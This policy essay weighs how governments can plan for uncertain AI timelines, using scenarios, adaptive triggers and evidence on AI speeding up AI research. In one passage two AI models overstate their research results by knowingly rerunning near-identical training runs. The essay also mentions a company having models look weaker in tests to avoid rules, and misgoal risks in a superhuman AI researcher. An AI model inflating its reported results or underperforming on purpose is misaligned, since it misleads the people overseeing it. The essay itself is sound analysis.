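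Organisations can also depend less on forecasts by shortening *y* in the inequality. NCSC advises them to choose systems that can switch easily between sets of algorithms. An organisation that could migrate in six months would still have to worry about its old secrets, but it could respond to most new threats as they appeared.

### The same sum for an AI decision

Suppose an education ministry is deciding whether to redesign its accountancy degrees because AI may take over much of the work. The numbers here are invented, apart from the forecast. A new curriculum takes three years to design and approve, so *y* is 3. The last students on the old course therefore start in late 2029. They study for four years and then need ten years of work to repay the cost of their training, so *x* is 14. Together, *x* and *y* come to 17 years, so the old degree has to stay valuable until about 2043.

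Here *z* is the time until AI does most of the work for which those students trained. The closest available figures are the LEAP panel's forecasts of AGI, roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Drawing a straight line between them gives a little over 25% by 2043. The chance for accountants could be higher, because LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and AI might master accountancy before many of the others. It could also be lower, because employers may be slow to adopt AI even once it can do the work.

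A one-in-four chance that a whole year group's training loses its value is worth acting on. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. If they are right, *z* is about as short as *y*, and the new curriculum could also be out of date when it arrives.

The comparison with cryptography is limited because an agency that is behind on its migration knows what to install, while the ministry doesn't know what to teach instead. If it cuts accountancy places and AI then progresses slowly, the country will be short of accountants. The calculation shows that the ministry can't wait for certainty, but choosing a policy still takes judgement. A staged response would be to add AI tools to existing courses within a year, revise the curriculum within three years and leave the number of places unchanged until there is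 better evidence.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can respond to observed effects such as lost jobs. That is reasonable for a retraining grant, which a government can pay within months. Waiting for such effects works less well for degrees, because by the time unemployed accountants show up in the statistics, four more year groups will be partway through the old accounting course.

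### Shared dates

A single organisation needs a long-range forecast because of lead time. Publishing the dates also helps organisations that depend on each other to coordinate. A bank can't use post-quantum encryption with a customer whose browser doesn't support it, and neither can use it until engineers agree on a common protocol. A bank that was ready five years before everyone else would gain little. A common deadline gives suppliers a reason to have products ready and buyers a reason to budget for them. It also helps an organisation keep to its plan when its leaders change, which NCSC expects to happen more than once at most large organisations during the migration.

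The semiconductor industry planned around shared target dates for decades. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975, he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years. The industry later turned this extrapolation, known as "Moore's law", into a timetable. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published its first national roadmap in the early 1990s. An international version followed at the end of the decade and continued until 2016.

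The roadmaps set targets for the size of chip features up to 15 years ahead and listed the equipment and materials manufacturers would need to make them. A chipmaker can't move to a smaller size until one supplier has built a machine that prints finer patterns and others have developed suitable chemicals and testing equipment. Each of these takes years, and a supplier that finishes long before the others has nobody to sell to. The tables in the international roadmap also used colours to separate problems with a known solution from those without one, so governments and universities could see years in advance where research money would be most useful.

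The roadmaps were useful partly because everyone used the same dates, whether or not those dates were the best possible forecast. Power companies, chipmakers and data-centre builders also depend on one another, so a shared timeline for AI's electricity demand could help them. A shared timeline for AI's abilities is harder to imagine, because AI has no unit comparable to the nanometres in which chipmakers could set a common target.

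### Targets and forecasts

China has the clearest government example of staged dates for AI. In August 2025, its State Council published *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI+" Action*, with goals about two, five and ten years away:

- **By 2027**, China should have integrated AI widely and deeply into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. Adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70%.
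- **By 2030**, adoption should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be an important source of growth.
- **By 2035**, China should have entered a new stage of intelligent economy and intelligent society.

The later goals are vaguer, and the last has no number. That is sensible for a ten-year goal, but it makes failure almost impossible to demonstrate. Even the 70% figure is hard to check, because the document doesn't specify whether it refers to people, companies or devices, and the results might be very different for each.

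These are targets that someone wants to meet, rather than forecasts of what they expect to happen. The State Council's 70% target doesn't imply that Chinese officials think 70% adoption is the most likely outcome, or that they give it any particular probability. A government can reasonably set a target that it has only a 40% chance of meeting, if aiming high makes officials work harder. An analyst would therefore be wrong to list the target as a forecast. Officials whose careers depend on the adoption figure also have a motive to overstate it.

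It is easy to make this mistake with Mosca's inequality. In the table above, *z* comes from a forecast, but *y* comes from official deadlines, which are targets. The White House order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies may finish late if Congress doesn't provide the money. A careful planner would base *y* on a forecast of the actual completion date, and the result would probably be worse.

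### When published dates change the outcome

Critics object that a published timeline can influence what it predicts, as the semiconductor roadmaps did. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001. The 1997 edition moved the date to 1999, and Intel was selling such chips that year. Companies had treated the original schedule as a pace to beat, which is probably part of the reason its forecast was two years too late.

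Supporters can reply that the industry published the roadmap to get smaller chips sooner, so being wrong in that direction was a success. A warning, by contrast, is meant to prevent the harm it describes. Mosca and Piani publish their survey so that organisations will migrate in time, and if they all do, the codebreaking machine will do little harm when it arrives. People might then call the warning exaggerated, as some did after engineers fixed the "millennium bug" in time for the year 2000.

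Publishing a shared date can focus effort on a problem, but it does little when more effort wouldn't solve it. The chip industry's 2001 international roadmap projected chips running at over 10 gigahertz by 2010, but heat kept ordinary processors at around 3 or 4.

The reply is weakest where people disagree about whether they want the milestone at all. Nearly everyone in the semiconductor industry wanted smaller chips, but many people would prefer that AI not automate AI research soon, or at least not before there are safeguards. If a government published a forecast that this will happen by 2028 so that regulators could prepare, some AI companies and investors would try to reach it sooner. There is little evidence on how strong this effect is for AI. The government could give regulators the forecast privately, but it would then lose the benefits of a shared date.

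## The case for preparing for many futures instead of one date

Suppose the education ministry in the accountancy example asks experts when AI will be able to do most office work. Some leaders of AI companies would say before 2030. The median expert on the LEAP panel sees a one-in-four chance that AGI will come after 2065, assuming it comes this century. The ministry can't write one curriculum for both dates. Critics of staged planning think it should stop looking for a date and instead choose policies that would work tolerably well in several futures, changing them as evidence comes in.

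Sarma and colleagues argue at length in their RAND report for preparing for many possible AGI futures instead of one date. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. Experts could take too long to agree about AGI, because even people in the same organisation looking at the same data reach very different conclusions. The report reviews other people's research and adds no new data. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed them and checked the facts and references.

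### Which signals to trust

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about where AI is heading:

| Evidence | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capable AI |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can all be wrong together |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions differ, and the people surveyed may be unrepresentative |
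| Scaling laws, the observed link between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it | Medium | The link may break if methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a long way |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree about how fast AI will spread |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it has predicted anything. The third "high" is generous, since Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

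The low rating for specific dates is easier to defend. When researchers repeated their large survey of AI experts a year later, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A ministry that had planned around the first survey would have had to redo its plans after the second.

### Policies for any timeline

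Some policies are worth having whenever AGI arrives. For governments, Sarma and colleagues give the examples of expert staff, the ability to test advanced AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for coordinating with other countries. Other policies depend on the timeline. Strict safety rules for the coming year make sense only if dangerous AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them.

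Most policies have some parts that are slow to build and others that are quick to expand. Sarma and colleagues would tie help for displaced workers to observed job losses, but they point out that governments need years to build retraining programmes and create benefits that workers can take from job to job. A government could therefore build the system now and decide later how much to spend through it. Planning the slow and quick parts separately is probably more useful than labelling the whole policy as one or the other.

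Planning for one early date also carries a political risk. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned that if AI progress paused, politicians might decide that earlier warnings had been false and lose interest in regulation. Meanwhile, computing power would keep getting cheaper and more businesses would come to depend on AI. When progress resumed, it could be faster than before and affect more people. Progress has sped up since Leicht wrote, but a government that relies on skilled staff instead of a predicted date would be better prepared whether progress pauses or speeds up.

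### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is hard for governments to decide when to act on any new technology. Early on, a government can change the technology's course fairly easily, but it doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

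Better forecasts would help with the first half of this dilemma, but Collingridge doubted that they would ever be good enough. He preferred decisions that are easy to correct. A hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans could keep its records in a format that rival systems can use, and have its radiologists still read some scans themselves. It could then drop the system in five years without having predicted what would go wrong. The OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies that stand the test* recommends regulatory "sandboxes", where companies try new products under temporary rules while regulators learn which rules need to change.

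This advice doesn't cover irreversible decisions, which need more evidence beforehand. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), it can't recall the copies.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, which planners use to test a policy. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios that differ on six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. For example, a high score for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for security means AI is mostly safe and under control.

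| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows are the best argument for the method. AI is equally capable in both scenarios. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace their office staff, unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad. A labour ministry with a perfect forecast of AI's capability in 2030 still wouldn't know which of these to expect.

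Officials stress-test a policy by asking, for each scenario, whether the policy would still work, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change today. The scenarios leave out UK government action so that departments can add their own policies and compare the results. Officials can also work backwards from a future they would like, or add a shock, such as the discovery that a safety test everyone trusted does not work.

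The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023. It started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used a similar method. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, then reduced the 512 possible combinations to about ten types of future. It dropped futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them less useful to policymakers, though still plausible. A set of scenarios chosen this way is not a fair sample of what might happen, so if four out of five end badly, that doesn't make a bad outcome 80% likely.

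By 2026, the Government Office for Science had to rewrite all five of its scenarios. It noted that the length of software tasks AI could complete had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. It turned "AI Wild West", which had assumed continued progress, into a second slow scenario called "Open Frontier". It merged two scenarios about dangerous AI into "Take-Off" and added "Augmented Growth" to better balance risks and opportunities. It also separated job displacement from adoption, since AI can be widely used without replacing many workers.

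The original uncertainties, by contrast, needed only small adjustments. This is some evidence that planners can identify the right questions years ahead even when they can't answer them. But the scenarios lasted only about three years, so a department that uses them has to keep updating its plans, as it would with a forecast.

Departments can also narrow the range of scenarios again. When the UK's health department adapted the scenarios, it assumed highly capable AI and used only the last three. It reasoned that the important question for the health service is how to use advanced AI, whether or not it arrives by a certain year. That is a fair choice for a study of advanced AI's effects, but a hospital plan that works in all three scenarios could still fail if progress is slow.

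### Adding probabilities

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. appliedAI's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, from a German nonprofit institute, does give them. It describes three speeds of progress over 36 months, using evidence from early 2026:

- In the plateau (5%), AI improves only slightly, and most change comes from organisations adopting what already exists.
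- If progress continues at its recent pace (50%), AI agents handle longer and more complicated work under moderate supervision.
- If progress accelerates (45%), AI helps to speed up its own development and can run large projects with little human help.

appliedAI arrived at these numbers by judgement, after reviewing AI design, autonomous agents, the automation of AI research and robotics. It gave the plateau only 5% because all four were advancing quickly. For example, it reported that AI was already writing about 90% of the code at Anthropic. Even in the UK's Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, so the slowest future that British officials considered plausible was not far from what one leading company was already doing.

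The split between 50% and 45% has less support. Part of appliedAI's evidence for acceleration is that the heads of AI companies expect it, and they benefit if investors believe them. The estimate still gives planners reason to prepare for both steady and accelerating progress.

appliedAI then sorts its proposals by these probabilities. It lists 20 "no-regret" measures for any of the three futures, such as retraining programmes and help for small firms that want to use AI. Another 13 are conditional. Europe would need more computing capacity under either steady or accelerating progress, a combined 95% chance, but would need emergency tax measures mainly if progress accelerates.

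appliedAI stops at 36 months because it thinks that uncertainty beyond that makes projections useless for decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the lead times of power stations and other infrastructure.

### Robust decision-making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems such as long-term water supply, where experts can't agree on probabilities. The analyst starts with a proposed plan and uses a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. The analyst then finds out what the futures in which the plan fails have in common, and changes the plan so that it fails in fewer of them. A common measure of failure is regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for that future.

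In this invented example, a government is deciding how to prepare for job losses among office workers. The figures are total costs in millions of pounds, including the harm to workers who get no help in time, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Slow AI progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 60 (30) | 200 (140) | 140 |
| Build a small retraining system that can expand | 20 (20) | 30 (0) | 90 (30) | 30 |
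| Retrain everyone now | 100 (100) | 80 (50) | 60 (0) | 100 |

The small system is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than £30 million worse than the best. With these costs, waiting has a lower expected cost than the small system only if the chance of slow progress is above 60%, and retraining everyone now does only if the chance of fast progress is above 62.5%. The government therefore doesn't need to settle whether the chance of fast progress is 20% or 50%, since the small system is the best choice at both. At appliedAI's probabilities, the small system's expected cost is £56.5 million, against £72 million for retraining everyone and £120 million for waiting.

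The best plan depends on the costs, which are also guesses. A moderate plan can be worse than either extreme, just as half a bridge is worse than a whole bridge or none. Still, it is often easier to judge whether a probability is above 60% than to say exactly what it is.

### An adaptive pathway for testing AI models

An adaptive pathway is a plan with several routes and rules for moving between them. Planners choose which measurements to watch, called signposts, and the values at which they will act or review the plan, called triggers. Under London's long-term flood plan, for example, engineers track sea level and other conditions, and can bring forward or delay upgrades to the Thames Barrier.

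The same approach could work for a law that requires independent testing of the most capable AI models before release. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines when AI can complete "multiweek software engineering projects" by itself. Suppose a government wants compulsory testing in force before AI agents can complete projects that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response:

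trigger level = 160 hours ÷ growth in task length during the lead time

METR's three estimates of how fast task length grows give these triggers:

| Growth per year | Trigger if the lead time is one year | Trigger if it is three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 44 hours | 116 hours |
| 6.9 times | 23 hours | 99 hours |
| 17 times | 9 hours | 79 hours |

With a lead time of one year, the right trigger could be anywhere from 9 to 44 hours. On the fastest trend, the government is already late, because METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026. With a lead time of three months, a trigger of 80 hours is early enough, or almost exactly so, on all three trends. The pathway could then look like this:

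1. The government immediately hires testers, arranges access to companies' models and passes a law that allows a minister to make testing compulsory. These steps are worth taking on any timeline, and they cut the lead time from a year to three months.
2. The testers give each major new model a set of unpublished software projects and estimate the length at which it succeeds half the time.
3. When a model reaches 80 hours, or two working weeks, the minister has 30 days to make testing compulsory or explain to parliament why not. The remaining two months are for putting the rules into effect.
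4. If a model gives serious help with cyberattacks before then, the minister acts without waiting for the trigger. If progress stalls for two years, testing stays voluntary and some of the testers move to checking AI systems already in use.

The government still needs a forecast, but only for three months ahead instead of several years. The pathway also leaves room for judgement, which if-then commitments are designed to reduce. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises a particular response in advance. For example, an AI company may pledge to add certain safeguards if its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

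### Should triggers be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing a policy but doubt that "trip wires" should change it automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They also argue that thresholds are hard to choose in advance, that people dispute a threshold's importance once AI crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

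The lack of reaction to past milestones is weak evidence against automatic triggers, because few governments had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. If anything, it suggests that milestones are easy to ignore unless someone has agreed beforehand what they will mean.

A better objection is that thresholds are hard to choose and measure. One event that would make appliedAI recalculate its probabilities is a METR task length above 24 hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to show whether AI had already passed that level. The other trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI automating more than half of AI research. AI companies hold the best evidence of that and may not want to share it. A company that expects a high score to bring new rules also has a reason to make its model look weaker in tests.

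These problems matter less when a trigger only starts a review, because a false alarm then takes up just a few weeks of officials' time. But officials can hold a review and change nothing. Requiring the minister to act or publicly explain why not, as in the testing example, is a compromise that allows for a faulty measurement or an unexpected situation. A fully automatic rule is easier to justify when the response is cheap and reversible and a delay could be disastrous.

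### Cost and delay

Critics say that preparing for many futures costs too much. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that money spent on an unlikely future isn't available for present problems, and that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. They also acknowledge that someone could defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

The label "no-regret" can hide these costs. appliedAI's no-regret list includes ambitious research into new European AI designs and government contracts for promising start-ups. Europe could easily regret the spending if the research failed or the start-ups went bankrupt. A measure deserves the label only if it would be better than other uses of the money in every future considered, and few measures meet that test. Supporters of the approach can reply that the cheapest preparations, such as hiring testers and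 passing a law for later use, cost little compared with building the wrong thing. But they still need to consider cost when choosing between their proposals, and appliedAI ranks its 33 measures only by probability, impact and urgency.

Another complaint is that scenarios give officials an excuse to do nothing. With five futures and no probabilities, a department can nearly always find one in which its current plan works, or call for more study. A finance ministry could make this harder by refusing to fund a long-term plan until the department has named the scenario in which the plan does worst and a signpost that would show it approaching.

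The approach also assumes there will be time to watch the signposts and respond. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. They conclude that governments should start immediately on whatever they can finish quickly.

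## The case that AI will outrun long-range plans

Planners who use staged plans need time to finish each stage before the next begins, and those who use adaptive pathways need time to notice a signpost and respond. Some forecasters think planners may have very little time. AI companies now use AI to build better AI. If this speeds up progress enough, changes that a staged timeline places three to ten years away could arrive in the next year or two.

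### The research feedback loop

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes how companies now divide research between AI and people. AI agents write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI did all of this without human help, the process would be "recursive self-improvement".

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps:

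1. A more capable model does more research work.
2. That work, together with the computing power available for experiments, increases the total research effort.
3. The extra effort makes the next model more capable, and the loop starts again.

Two things can weaken the loop. Researchers who work ten times faster still have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. Easy discoveries also tend to come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. The loop accelerates only if the gains from better AI outweigh both problems.

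A trend line can't show whether AI progress will speed up or slow down. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles in a year. Under ordinary trend extrapolation, every later doubling also takes a year. But each doubling might take 25% less time than the one before if there is a strong feedback loop, or 25% longer if the loop is weak.

| Time each doubling takes | Growth after one year | After three years | After four years |
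|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 2 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 25% less than the last | 2 times | 29 times | No finite answer |
| 25% more than the last | 2 times | 6 times | 9 times |

In the second row, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Real progress would hit some limit first, but the formula can't be used to predict where. All three rows are the same for the first year, so a forecaster could be exactly right about next year and still not know which row applies.

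### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

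The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. After October 2025, it grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

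Readers can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it gave the plausible reason that this information could help other AI developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions. It also concluded that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year. Planners need to know this, but the public has to take it largely on trust.

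If AI progress stayed at twice its old rate, advances that would have taken three years would take 18 months, and those that would have taken ten years would take five. A planner would have to revise the staged timeline, but its stages would stay separate unless progress kept accelerating.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it might. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If computing power and algorithms each used to supply half the growth in effective compute, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Now suppose that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally:

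research effort = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the effort with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated four to nine times, then raised the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A tenfold increase is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth far more than nine new colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally reported about a 12-fold increase.

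If AI is already adding this much work, further improvement could add much more. But the calculation depends heavily on METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same formula gives about 2.6 times as much work instead of nine times.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

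All the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A successful slowdown would not prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast assumes that no such slowdown happens.

Their methods gave a range of dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
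|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

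The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent, since most of them rely on evidence about Anthropic. The last row is also weak because, in August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the project's model. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate is reasonable if that estimate is right, but if it is too high, the forecasters have discarded the most accurate ones.

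The bottom of METR's range would not be surprising. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone is making progress about 1.2 times as fast. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

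### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has been revising its forecast dates since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025. Within the project, Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's forecasts are the best documented. The early 2026 forecasts come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
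|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The forecasts are for different milestones, but they clearly moved later at first. An AI that matches top experts at nearly everything can also replace software engineers, so AGI can't arrive before the Automated Coder. When Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, his median for AGI must have been at least that late, a year or more later than it was in April 2025. The dates moved earlier again during 2026.

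These revisions can be read as honest forecasting. Forecasters who expect their next revision to bring a date forward should make it now, so good forecasts shouldn't keep moving in a predictable direction, and these moved both ways. The group also explained its changes, citing in April faster growth in METR's task length and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that an Automated Coder would need, which nobody has measured, from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That personal judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using.

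Dates that move this much may be useless for planning. In April, the group thought events were unfolding at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. In November, it thought AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz argues that much of that revision should have come earlier, because Anthropic's estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times came six weeks before METR's assessment. If he is right, part of the change came from forecasters responding late to evidence that was already available.

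Both readings can be true, because an honest forecaster's estimates can still be unstable. The revisions matter to a planner if they would have changed a decision. Kokotajlo's medians were between one and four years ahead throughout. A government that trusted them and needed three years to pass a law would have concluded each time that it should start immediately. But it could not have used the medians to choose between a 2027 and a 2029 deadline.

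The choice of which forecasters to trust makes a much larger difference. The LEAP panel's median date for AGI is about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's dates, though the two define AGI differently and the panel answered before METR's assessment.

### Evidence against imminent automation

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a more direct test by the research group Epoch AI. The group tested whether AI could make a discovery in machine learning comparable to one that people had recently made. For the comparison, it chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

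GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each given 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a training method, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results. Neither model had seen the paper about the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

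Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck, and their records show they knew this would inflate the scores. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human method in their training data but still failed to match it. They therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as finding one.

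Epoch AI's test covered a single task, and AI can be very useful to a research team before it can replace one. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might. The test is therefore weak evidence against a doubled pace. It is stronger evidence that a company still needs people to choose experiments and check results, both of which a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do.

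*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay that predates METR's assessment, objects that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified answers. METR acknowledged the same weakness in its own evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Deciding what to research involves many such tasks.

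Sceptics can also accept the acceleration but dispute its cause. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Acceleration from a new training method could fade as developers exhaust the method's potential. Reasoning models can't fully explain METR's result, because the first ones came out in 2024, within METR's comparison period. But their effect shows that progress can accelerate without a feedback loop.

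The assessment persuaded Davidson that full automation of AI research is closer, but it was only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubled pace is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration almost immediately. The shortage could still stop it later, when AI produces far more ideas than companies have chips to test. In an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the whole debate rests on weak data and that experiments would be the best way to get better data.

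### Acting within the current year

If this view is right, a government should prioritize what it can finish in the next twelve months. A staged plan might leave safety rules for highly autonomous AI to its three-year stage, after a year of study. But AI could automate research before the study leads to a law, and the problems the plan expected in ten years could follow within months. AISI warns that faster progress could outrun the ability to measure what AI can do and to develop and test safeguards.

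Some useful steps are quick enough. METR assessed Anthropic in eleven weeks, so a government could have outside evaluators examine every leading company within a year. Outside evaluations matter because published information may be out of date. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

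Lifland and colleagues want much stronger action, ideally a pause across the industry followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to ensure that a Superhuman AI Researcher would pursue the goals its developers intend, and that using one to build its successors would therefore be extremely dangerous. A pause would be expensive if the forecast were wrong, so it needs better evidence than a programme of inspections does.

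Expectations about AI can shift by decades before a long government budget ends. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who recalled that when the EU negotiated its current seven-year budget, officials expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. In 2025, she expected this in 2026. Negele and colleagues thought AGI might plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. A government that prepared only for 2030 to 2040 would have nothing ready if AGI arrived in 2027.

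Planners can act this year and still continue slower work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, but also if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. The education ministry could, by next autumn, make it easier for accountancy students to change course, and still continue its three-year revision of the curriculum. How soon those students need the help also depends on how quickly employers change accounting work, and AI could be slow to affect that work even if it transforms AI research first.

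## The case that effects will lag behind capabilities

An AI system that can do an accountant's work won't replace any accountants until a software company builds a product around it, firms buy the product, and managers and regulators decide what it may do without a person checking. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published two weeks after *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect such changes to take decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that AI does good or harm when people use it, so planners should worry less about how fast capabilities develop and more about how people use them.

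"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The paper predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities keep improving quickly. A new model's test scores, whether record-setting or disappointing, are therefore not evidence for or against that prediction.

### Four stages

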